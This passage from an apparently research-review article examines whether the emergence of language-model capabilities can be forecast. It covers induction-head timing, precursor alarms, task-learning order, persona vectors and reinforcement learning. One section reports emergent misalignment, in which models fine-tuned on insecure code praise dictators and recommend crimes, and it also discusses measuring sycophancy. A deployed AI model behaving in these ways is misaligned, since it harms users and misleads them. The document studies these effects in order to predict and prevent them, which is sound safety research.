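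The calculation starts with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. A program then keeps only the probabilities of the listed options and rescales them to add up to one. It counts the answer as right if the correct option has the highest probability.

The last two steps depend on the wrong options as well. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and there are three wrong ones. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is right. If one wrong option gets all of it, the model is wrong. As models grow, they often give more probability to the wrong options too. A model might therefore lose a question it used to get right:

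| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | right |
| Medium | 10% | 15% | wrong |
| Large | 30% | 20% | right |

In this invented example, the probability of the correct option rises steadily, but the result changes twice.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues computed, for each question, the correlation between models' scores and the computation used to train them. On a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. That share fell to 40 per cent when they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, and it was lower still when the score was accuracy. The Brier score barely helped, although it is continuous, because it also depends on the wrong options.

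A larger test does not solve this problem, because the errors may not cancel out. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, whether accuracy changes depends on whether either was close to beating the correct option. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise with that of the correct option, which gives some hope of predicting them. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

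This problem differs from the missing circuit in the smaller Chinchilla models. A model may have a working mechanism for choosing the most probable option and still pick the wrong one, because its knowledge of the subject leads it to give a false answer a higher probability.

### A date, a probability or hindsight

The metric argument is the most useful of these explanations for forecasting the model size at which a capability will appear, provided that smaller models already improve steadily on each token. It is not a mechanistic account. The quantization model could predict the size for a capability that smaller models lack entirely, but only if the forecaster knows how often that capability helps predict the training text.

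Zhao and colleagues' approach gives a probability, and only after some runs have succeeded. If ten small models all fail, the true success rate at that size could be zero, but ten failures would not be very surprising even if the rate were 26 per cent. Those two rates suggest very different predictions for a model ten times larger. Fine-tuning the small models on the task might help to distinguish between the two rates.

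Baherwani and colleagues give the most detailed account of what happens inside a model, but their test uses attention patterns from a checkpoint that already has the capability. It can therefore explain a jump only after it happens, unless researchers can recognise the patterns while they are still forming. Neither they, Michaud and colleagues, nor Zhao and colleagues predicted how large a model would have to be to gain a specific capability that no model yet had.

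## Can a mechanism show in advance when a capability will appear during training?

A developer can examine a model during training. If one part of a circuit always forms before the rest, finding that part, called a precursor, could warn the developer that a capability is coming before any behavioural test shows it. The warning has to come early to be useful, so researchers also measure its lead, the amount of training between the warning and the capability.

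Induction heads are a natural test case because they form abruptly, occur in models of very different sizes, and usually rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

### A date from the training settings

A developer can estimate when induction heads will form before training begins, without looking inside any model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small transformers on a billion tokens of web text each. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of texts a model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each text. At each checkpoint they measured how much attention the best head paid to the correct earlier token in a repeated random sequence. They dated the induction head to the point where this score began to rise. The number of updates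 this took, U, roughly followed

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Each update uses B · C tokens, so the number of training tokens, N, is

N = U · B · C = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Suppose a developer uses 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update. The numerator, e^13.26, is about 574,000. In the denominator, 16^0.37 is 2.79 and 1,024^0.62 is 73.5, which multiply to 205. The equation therefore predicts an induction head after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Other settings give very different dates:

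| Texts per update | Tokens per text | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 407 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches, the head forms after fewer updates but more tokens. Doubling the batch size makes each update more informative, but less than twice as informative.

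Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. But the settings ranged from 500 to 2 million tokens per update, and over such a wide range a high correlation can occur despite large errors in individual cases. The last row of the table uses the Pythia models' settings. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found almost no induction in five Pythia models at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at the next checkpoint, about 2.1 billion. The rise therefore began at least about 250 million tokens later than the equation predicts.

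Model size was the only factor without a significant effect when Aoyama and colleagues included it in the equation. If this holds generally, a developer could find out when a large model will form induction heads by training a small one with the same settings. But the evidence is thinner for larger models. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights themselves and took the rest, with up to 7 billion, from Pythia. All the Pythia models use the same batch and context sizes, so above 350 million weights the equation was tested on only one combination of settings.

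The equation also depends on the kind of data. Longer texts give the model more tokens and more repeated words per update, which helps it learn to copy, but they also give the induction head more wrong positions to choose from. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the help outweighs the difficulty in ordinary text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports the opposite for a simplified transformer that answers one question about each sequence. The time until an induction head forms in that model grows with the square of the context length.

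Forming induction heads early in training is not a sign of a better model, either. As Aoyama and colleagues increased the batch size from 4 to 512, the heads formed after fewer updates, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

### Which texts teach a model to copy

Batch size and context size affect when induction heads form, but whether they form at all depends on how much repetition the text contains. Aoyama and colleagues changed the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping the other settings the same. More repetition produced stronger heads but did not significantly change when they appeared. When only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeat, no induction heads formed.

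They then trained 60 models on artificial text to separate two properties of repetition. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" appears again later. *Frequency* is the share of all tokens that, like the second "Mrs", repeat the beginning of an earlier pair. *Reliability* is how often the same token then follows, as when the second "Mrs" is also followed by "Dursley". The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

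reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 90% | 16% |

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10 per cent and reliability was 90 per cent, but not when the two numbers were swapped, even though 9 per cent of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. The mechanism suggests that this is because copying usually gives the wrong answer when the same token follows again only one time in ten.

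Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often a skill would help. Induction is one of the few capabilities for which this is easy, because a developer can count repeated pairs in the training text before training starts.

### An early warning from the previous-token head

The equation predicts the same point in training for every run with the same settings, but the capability appears at different points in runs with different seeds. Howe tried to predict the point for each run separately by watching for the previous-token head to appear.

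Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings and different seeds. Each token in this language depends on the one before it, and some stretches of text repeat. Howe regularly tested the models on repeated random sequences and counted induction as present once repetition gave a model an advantage of 2 nats, or about seven times as much probability on the right token. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. (A step is one update of the weights.)

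Howe's alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. Runs with earlier alarms almost always developed induction earlier (the rank correlation was 0.977). The alarm preceded induction by a median of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the time induction took to develop.

An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to make it perform as well as possible, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps after induction had appeared. Loss drops because the model is learning to copy, so this alarm detects the change as it happens. The models' slight improvement at copying before the jump was even less useful, because its timing was almost uncorrelated with the timing of the jump (−0.03).

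The lead varied little, from 825 to 1,125 steps. The seeds therefore differed mostly in how long the previous-token head took to form, and the rest of the circuit followed after a fairly constant delay. From the other runs alone, a forecaster could narrow the appearance of induction only to a range of 1,750 steps. The alarm narrowed that range to 300 steps. Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of the forecast range, and induction appeared within the range in all of the other 15.

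To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten trained on a version of the language without repeats, and five had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of the 15.

Howe then fixed the rule, published it, and tested it on new models. The first test used wider models trained on less repetitive text, and the second used a new language that Howe generated. Induction appeared within the forecast range in 10 of 10 runs in the first test and 9 of 10 in the second, and there were no false alarms among the six models that could not learn it. A rule that was right 80 per cent of the time would still succeed in ten out of ten runs about one time in nine, so the tests measure the rule's accuracy only roughly, but they make it unlikely that the rule merely fitted the original 30 runs.

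### A language that set off false alarms

The alarm worked partly because of the language Howe had chosen. Outside the repeated stretches, only the current token helped to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token was useful only for the repeats. Howe therefore designed a second language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats, as it often does in real text.

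In ten models that could not learn induction, the previous-token head formed anyway and set off a false alarm every time. Howe had predicted this failure and had set a stricter rule beforehand, which also requires a slight improvement in copying at the same test. The stricter rule gave no false alarms in these models. In ten other models that did learn induction, it ranked the dates when they learned it in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The improvement in copying alone was unreliable, since it gave brief false alarms in two runs.

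A previous-token head is part of the induction circuit but is also useful for other things, so finding one does not show that the rest of the circuit will form. Many precursors probably have this weakness. The more widely useful a part is, the more likely it is to form for some other reason.

Howe also checked public models trained on real text, from Pythia and two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2. In all of them the previous-token head appeared before induction. One OLMo-2 model had the head at 1 billion training tokens but could not copy until the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion. The checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead precisely. Because every model learned induction, the check also could not test for false alarms, where the head appears but induction never follows. The smallest Pythia model later lost much of its induction,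 so even a correct forecast of when a capability will appear does not guarantee that the finished model will have it.

False alarms were a bigger problem when Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 training runs of small networks. On one set of tasks, no signal could keep the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. Networks that would never generalise looked closer to doing so than networks that were about to. Another signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a follow-up test showed that it was mostly detecting the changes Howe had made to the training.

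### A fixed gap or a fixed ratio?

The lead of 975 steps does not survive a change in the speed of learning. When Howe halved the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, the lead became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs with various settings, the alarm instead came after a fairly constant fraction of the time to induction, with a median of 84 per cent. This gives

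date of induction ≈ 1.19 × date of alarm

Howe noticed this pattern only after seeing the runs, so it needed a separate test. Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the date of the alarm and trained five models with a new learning rate. All five developed induction within that range.

The ratio applies more widely than the fixed gap but is much less precise. Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,500:

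| Rule | Best guess | Forecast range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm plus 975 steps | 6,475 | 6,325 to 6,625 | 300 |
| 1.19 times the alarm | 6,545 | 6,105 to 7,480 | 1,375 |

The second range is almost as wide as the 1,750 steps that separated the earliest and latest of the original 30 runs. It may be wider than necessary, since the five new models all acquired induction at between 1.16 and 1.23 times the step of the alarm. But a developer who has changed the learning rate and has no earlier runs to compare with would learn that induction is close, but little about exactly when it will appear. Howe can only guess that the 84 per cent arises because different skills compete for the same updates, and does not know whether other capabilities would have the same ratio.

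### A ratio fitted on public models

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, found a similar ratio in models trained on real text. Dong counted a head as formed when its attention score passed 0.5, and found that in five Pythia models the induction head took 1.241 times as long to form as the previous-token head. Dong then kept that ratio fixed and used it to predict when the induction heads of six more Pythia models would form, based on when their previous-token heads had formed. All six predictions were within 25 per cent, the limit Dong had set beforehand, and the median error was 5 per cent. The ratio in an OLMo model with a billion weights was 1.244.

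This is close to Howe's 1.19, but the agreement is partly luck. Each ratio depends on the score at which a head counts as formed, and Howe and Dong chose different scores.

Dong's test was also easier than it sounds. Five of the six new models were versions of Pythia trained on text with the duplicates removed. According to Aoyama and colleagues' equation, all Pythia models should form induction heads at the same time, because they share their batch and context sizes. In each of the five models that Howe examined, the change came between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, which is consistent with the equation as far as the checkpoints can show. Ignoring the precursor and guessing 1.5 billion tokens for all five would have given an error of at most about 40 per cent, and possibly much less. Dong compared the precursor with 200 randomly chosen heads, which gave an error of 42.5 per cent, but a single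 guess for every model would be a harder baseline to beat.

The models were also public, and other researchers had already published the point in training at which Pythia forms induction heads. Dong's predictions were therefore tested on models left out of the fit, but they were not strictly prospective forecasts. Howe's tests on newly trained models were prospective, although the evidence of what Howe fixed and when comes from Howe's own public code repository rather than an independent registry.

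### Why would the gap be predictable?

Dong, unlike Howe, offers a theory of the ratio. It supposes that a circuit is useless until all its parts are in place, so that training does not reward a partial circuit. Imagine that in any short stretch of training each missing part has one chance in ten of falling into place by accident. Two missing parts will then do so together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000. Each additional part multiplies the expected wait by the same factor. Dong writes this factor as e^β, so that a circuit with K parts takes

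e^(β(K−1))

times as long to form as its precursor, which is one part.

Induction has two parts and a ratio of 1.241, which makes β about 0.22. For the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary, in which Dong counts four parts, the formula gives e^(0.22 × 3), or about 1.9. The measured ratio was 2.1. Dong made this comparison after the results were known and does not count it as a prediction.

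Results on some artificial tasks support the theory. Dong built circuits partway and measured how long networks took to finish them. With three parts missing, the median time was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part one and 5,412 for a five-part one. The number of missing parts affected the time much more than the circuit's total size did.

The numbers from language models fit less well. On an artificial task where an incomplete circuit gives no benefit, each extra part multiplied the wait by more than 11. In Pythia, the factor was only about 1.25. Dong attributes the difference to real circuits forming mostly in stages that are each useful, with only a small step that needs every part at once. This is plausible, but it means researchers have to measure the factor for each new circuit and cannot work it out from the number of parts.

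In another of Dong's experiments, a precursor would have misled a forecaster. Dong trained a model with 70 million weights on plain text for 3,600 steps, then mixed in many repeated passages. The same mixture had produced induction within about 500 steps in a model without the extra training on plain text. This time induction did not appear in the next 4,400 steps, even though its precursor, the previous-token head, had kept growing throughout the wait. The loss had also fallen smoothly, giving no sign of trouble.

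Dong suspected that the other heads had already specialized in different tasks. Resetting only the weights that control where heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in all six trials, while resetting the weights that control what they copy never did. A forecaster may therefore need to know both whether the precursor is present and whether the model has heads available to learn the new capability.

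Both papers are single-author preprints from July 2026, and nearly all their evidence about timing comes from induction. Replication by another group would be valuable, especially on real text with dense checkpoints and several seeds, which neither study had.

### Can the timing be random and still predictable?

Baherwani and colleagues concluded that capabilities emerge at random times because models find the right attention patterns by chance. The precursor results are compatible with this finding, although Dong calls them a counterexample. A precursor can form at an unpredictable time and still help predict when the capability will follow. Nobody could have known before Howe's runs started which seeds would be slow, but the slow seeds could be identified from the previous-token head about 975 steps ahead.

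Studies differ on how much the random seed matters. The slowest of Howe's 30 runs took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Aoyama and colleagues ran six of their settings with three seeds each and found little variation. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues of 50 training runs as evidence that models acquire representations at largely the same time whatever the seed. Baherwani and colleagues found much more variation, perhaps partly because they tested each task with a single prompt.

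When the random seed has little effect on when a capability appears, the training settings may already predict the timing well enough, and a precursor adds little. Precursors are most useful for capabilities whose timing varies a lot between runs, but nobody has yet tested one on such a capability in a language model of realistic size.

### Do models learn tasks in the same order?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of abilities. They wrote 91 tasks, of which 53 are simple, such as putting a word in capitals or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights and recorded when each model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on each task. They compared these results across ten models, although they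 give the number as nine elsewhere in the paper.

The order was similar across models. The average rank correlation over the 45 possible pairs of models was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then grammatical endings, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Liu and colleagues call this shared order an implicit curriculum.

Such an order could help a developer see whether a run is on schedule and which task is likely to come next. But the correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead dated each task by when a model reached a fixed share of its own best score. They also placed every task that a model never learned at the end of that model's order, so two models count as agreeing about a task that neither can do. And in 22 of 76 cases, a model reached the threshold on a combined task before it reached the threshold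 on at least one of the task's parts.

The order comes entirely from test scores. Liu and colleagues looked inside the models for a second experiment, in which they tried to predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop without testing the model on it during training. For each task they averaged the model's internal activity over prompts that it had answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves. The predicted accuracy on task *c* at checkpoint *t* was a weighted sum of the accuracies on other tasks at the same checkpoint,

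predicted accuracy_c(t) = Σ_j w_j · accuracy_j(t)

where the weights w_j depend on how similar the internal activity is. For example, if translating French into English and writing in capitals each had a weight of one half, and the model scored 60 and 90 per cent on them, it should score 75 per cent on translating into capitals.

Over 26 combined tasks in nine models, the average R² for each model was between 0.68 and 0.84. This R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures how well their shapes match but not errors in level. For example, when Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to predict the combined ones in the largest model, R² was 0.86, but the predictions were off by 24 percentage points on average. With all tasks, the average error was 10 points for that model and ranged from 7 to 20 across the nine.

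Liu and colleagues cannot yet use this method to forecast the abilities of a model that does not exist. To predict accuracy on one task at 500 billion tokens, they need the accuracies on other tasks at that point, so a training run must already have reached it. To measure the model's internal activity on a task, they also need prompts that it answers correctly, so they cannot apply the method to a task that the model still always fails.

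A real forecast would use the activity and learning curves from a finished model to predict a new one. The stable order gives some reason to think this might work, but it would apply only to tasks the finished model had learned.

### From induction to larger capabilities

Howe criticises earlier work for proposing warning signs without treating them as forecasts. A proper test fixes the warning rule in advance, reports how far ahead the warning comes, counts false alarms and includes training runs in which the capability never appears. Howe meets these requirements for induction in small models, and Dong meets some of them. A developer of a large model would care about induction mainly as a step towards other capabilities.

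Dong followed one such step. The task was to learn a labelling rule from a few examples in the prompt, which draws on induction but requires more. Models acquired it much later than induction, when they acquired it at all:

| Weights | When the model learned to infer labels (steps) |
|---|---|
| 70 million | never (up to step 143,000) |
| 160 million | about 12,400 |
| 410 million | 3,933 |
| 1 billion | 3,822 |

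Pythia models of all these sizes form induction heads at about the same time. A forecaster who saw them in the smallest model might have expected the labelling skill to follow, but that skill also depended on size and never appeared there. Barez and colleagues report that some induction heads turn into a different kind of head later in training, which then accounts for most of the model's ability to learn from examples.

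Precursors of other capabilities may also be harder to track. Barez and colleagues note that a model's internal representations drift during training, so a classifier trained to detect a feature at one checkpoint works less well at another. Researchers don't need a classifier to find the previous-token head, because they can recognise it at any checkpoint by where it attends, but a precursor of planning or deception might have no such obvious sign.

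Counting false alarms would also be difficult. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no similar runs in which the capability failed to appear. Howe suggests creating such runs, for instance by removing the data that the capability needs. This is cheap for a two-layer transformer but very expensive at the largest sizes, so a developer would probably have to rely on false-alarm rates from smaller models.

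The most basic obstacle is not knowing what to look for. Researchers identified the previous-token head as a precursor by analyzing the internals of models that could already copy repeated text. For a capability that no model has yet, they would have to predict which part will form first, either by working it out from theory or by guessing from related capabilities.

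## Do forecasts survive a change of data, training method or architecture?

Developers rarely change only the size when they build a larger model. They usually train the new model on different text and in different stages, and they sometimes change its architecture. Any of these changes could invalidate a forecast that would have held if only the size had changed.

### Data that teach a model to use its context

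Aoyama and colleagues found that transformers form induction heads only if enough word pairs repeat in the training text. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) had already used images to study which properties of the training data make a transformer learn from the examples in its context.

In one experiment, transformers learned from sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels in its weights. It could also find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label. Copying worked in "bursty" sequences, where the ninth character had already appeared three times.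 In the other sequences the characters were random, so copying rarely helped.

The researchers tested whether a model had learned to use its context by showing it two characters it had never seen, with four examples of each and new labels. Memorised labels could not help, and guessing between the two new labels would score 50 per cent.

Chan and colleagues took their hypotheses from natural language, where most words are rare and word use is bursty, meaning that a name that appears once in an article tends to appear again soon. They expected both properties to favour learning from context. As predicted, models learned more from context when more of the sequences were bursty and when the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600. They also did so when each character had several possible labels, only one of which applied within any sequence. This last result makes sense if memorising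 and copying compete, because a memorised label is often wrong when a character has several, while the label in the context is always right.

Chan and colleagues were surprised that the models learned more from context when each character came in many different drawings, which makes it harder to recognise. They concluded afterwards that the variety had hampered memorising even more than it hampered copying. Someone who had asked only whether the new data made copying harder would have predicted that the models would learn less from context.

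Most of these models either memorised or copied, while large language models do both. Chan and colleagues suggested that skewed frequencies might allow both, since a model could memorise the common characters and use the context for the rare ones. They made the frequency of the character with rank *x* proportional to 1/x^α and varied α:

| α | Share of the ten most common of 12,800 characters | What the models learned |
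|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | to copy from context |
| 1 | 29% | to copy, and to memorise the common labels |
| 3 | 99.6% | to memorise common labels, though less well, and not to copy |

The hypothesis held at an α of about 1, roughly the value for words in many languages. Chan and colleagues treat that match as a coincidence and warn that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

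These forecasts, based on an account of what training on the data rewards, predicted the direction of each change's effect fairly well. They did not predict the size of the effects, and they concern small models that label pictures.

### Predicting a trait from fine-tuning data

Data can also change a model's character. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts how Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the same code was explained as being for a security course. Developers would like to predict the effect from the data before training.

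Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps. Researchers write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it. The model answers the same questions under both, and a second model discards answers that do not show the intended behaviour or make no sense. The researchers then average the model's activity over the remaining answers of each kind and subtract:

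v = average activity (trait) − average activity (opposite)

Adding a multiple of *v* to the residual stream while the model writes makes it show more of the trait.

The same direction can be used to score training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula. If *y* is the training answer to a prompt *x*, and *y′* is the answer that the model would have given by itself, then

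score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where *a* is the model's activity on that prompt and answer. The subtraction matters because a model learns little from an answer it would have given anyway. Suppose a rude training answer has a projection of 3.0 on the direction for rudeness. If the model's own answer has a projection of 2.8, the example will hardly make it ruder, but if its own answer has a projection of 0.5, the example could change it a lot.

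Chen, Arditi and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a trait's direction and how strongly the model then showed the trait. This shift can be measured only after fine-tuning, so it can't be used to forecast the result. A dataset's average score can be calculated before training, and it also helped predict which datasets would produce the trait.

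Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on individual examples. They mixed harmless and harmful examples in equal parts, removed those with the highest scores, and retrained the model. This worked well when the harmful examples resembled the questions used to measure the trait, as bad medical advice resembles the questions used to measure evil. It worked much less reliably for mistakes in school mathematics, which don't resemble those questions. Methods that also estimate how each example would change the weights worked better on such data but took about eight times as long.

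### Forecasts that fail for some datasets

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict changes that neither people nor language models could spot by reading the data. Their training examples never mentioned pandas, for instance, but fine-tuning on them made a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. To predict this, the researchers averaged the original model's activity over the training data, added a multiple of that average while the model answered questions, and counted how often it gave the answer in question. For a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the results were:

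| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but is far too low, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Even the close predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because Wang and colleagues tried several multiples and reported the best result as their prediction, whereas a forecaster would have to choose the multiple before knowing the result.

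Nadaf measured how far the first update of fine-tuning would shift a model's preference towards harmful answers on unrelated prompts. Across prompts, this measure had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the shift after up to 375 updates. Models trained on insecure code were expected to write harmful answers more often than those trained on the educational version, but they did so 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. A forecast of an internal measure can therefore be correct without predicting behaviour.

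It is also unclear how much examining a model's internals improves forecasts. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted failures without using internals. They had a language model rate how strongly each dataset encouraged bad behaviour, then combined the ratings with how often each kind of failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already gave bad answers. They tested the method on new datasets and on five models stronger than any used to build it. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, the method ranked the first higher 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 65 per cent for the best language model asked directly for a forecast. The failures were wrong choices on multiple-choice questions, which may not match behaviour in conversation. No experiment has compared this method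 with persona vectors on the same cases.

All these methods forecast traits of an existing model, and they are hard to extend to new capabilities. To find the direction for sycophancy, a researcher has to average the model's activations over sycophantic answers it has given. The same can't be done for correct proofs if the model can't yet write one.

### The same data with a different training method

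*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model on insecure code. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. After LoRA, 3.41 per cent of the model's answers were broadly misaligned, compared with 0.34 per cent after full fine-tuning, and the difference held across four random seeds.

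A score computed only from the data and the original model is the same for both methods, so it cannot predict this difference. The paper suggests that full fine-tuning can learn a separate solution for insecure code, while LoRA has to reuse the model's existing harmful persona. That explanation came after the result, and it cannot be a general rule because full fine-tuning does produce broad misalignment in some other models and with other data.

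Some internal structure survives a change of training method. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo-3, a model with seven billion weights. Vectors from 0.22 per cent of the way through pretraining could still steer the finished model, which had since been trained on example conversations and people's preferences and with reinforcement learning. The early vectors were only roughly similar to the later ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means identical directions). Humour had barely emerged as a usable direction even by the end of pretraining.

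### What does reinforcement learning add?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies use it to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. If this training only brings out abilities that the pretrained model (the base model) already has, a researcher could look for those abilities before the training begins.

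There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the best possible solution under such a penalty,

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y · e^(r/β)

where *r* is the reward for the answer *y*, and a larger β means a heavier penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the base model is right with probability *p*, the new probability of a right answer is

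p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The table uses a β for which e^(1/β) is 1,000:

| Base model, one attempt | Base model, at least once in 256 attempts | After training, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 9% |
| one in a billion | almost 0% | one in a million |

Preference training can make a model's rare successes reliable, but it does little for answers that the base model would almost never write. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used example answers to teach their models some unusual traits before strengthening those traits with preference training.

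Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and versions of them trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models overtook them. Since a model can guess a numerical answer correctly, the researchers also read some of the reasoning on hard problems and found that base models often reached the answer by valid steps.

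Given many attempts, the base model can solve more problems than the trained model, even if it scores lower on a single attempt. Suppose it solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, and that training raises A to 90 per cent but lowers B to zero. The average score for one attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A. The formula above doesn't allow a success rate to fall, so this loss must come from how training works in practice. For example, a model that never solves B during training gets no reward for it, while the updates for A change weights that solving B also depends on.

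In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found directions inside base models that make them perform particular reasoning steps, such as checking an earlier result. Adding these directions at suitable moments closed up to 91 per cent of the gap between a base model and a reasoning model on two sets of mathematics problems, while steering only about 12 per cent of the tokens. This is good evidence that the base model could already carry out the steps. But the researchers relied on the finished reasoning model to decide when to steer, so nobody could have used the method before a reasoning model existed.

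### Evidence for new skills

Other experiments found gains that are harder to explain as sharpening. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual, on a wide mixture of problems. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts would have about an 8 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, but this is unlikely to happen across a whole set of problems. The starting model had also learned from the answers of a larger reasoning model, so it was not an ordinary base model.

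The clearest evidence comes from a more artificial experiment, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that they could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions that had not been paired in training, and also got better at applying three or more in a row. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor ordinary training on correct answers to the combined problems produced this ability. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model could already do the separate steps of that task.

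If training only sharpens abilities the base model already has, the base model's best answers over many attempts give a rough ceiling for the trained model, and studying its internals would be useful mainly for finding abilities it rarely uses. If training teaches the model to combine skills, a forecaster who relied on that ceiling would underestimate the trained model. Studying the base model's internals could then reveal which skills are available, but not which of the many possible combinations training will build. Even with 25 functions, there are 15,625 ways to apply three in a row.

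Both views may be right, but about different training runs. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems of a kind that base models could sometimes solve, while Yuan and colleagues designed theirs so that the combination was new. What a forecaster can learn from a base model therefore depends on which problems the developer plans to train on and for how long, neither of which is visible in the weights.

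### An architecture that the mechanism suggested

One-layer transformers can't form induction heads because no earlier head shifts their keys, so Olsson and colleagues built the shift into the architecture. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

new key at j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1, during training. When *s* is 1, the head is ordinary. When *s* is 0, each position uses the previous token's key, so in the sequence A B C A B a query for B matches position 3 and the head copies C. Olsson and colleagues call this a smeared key.

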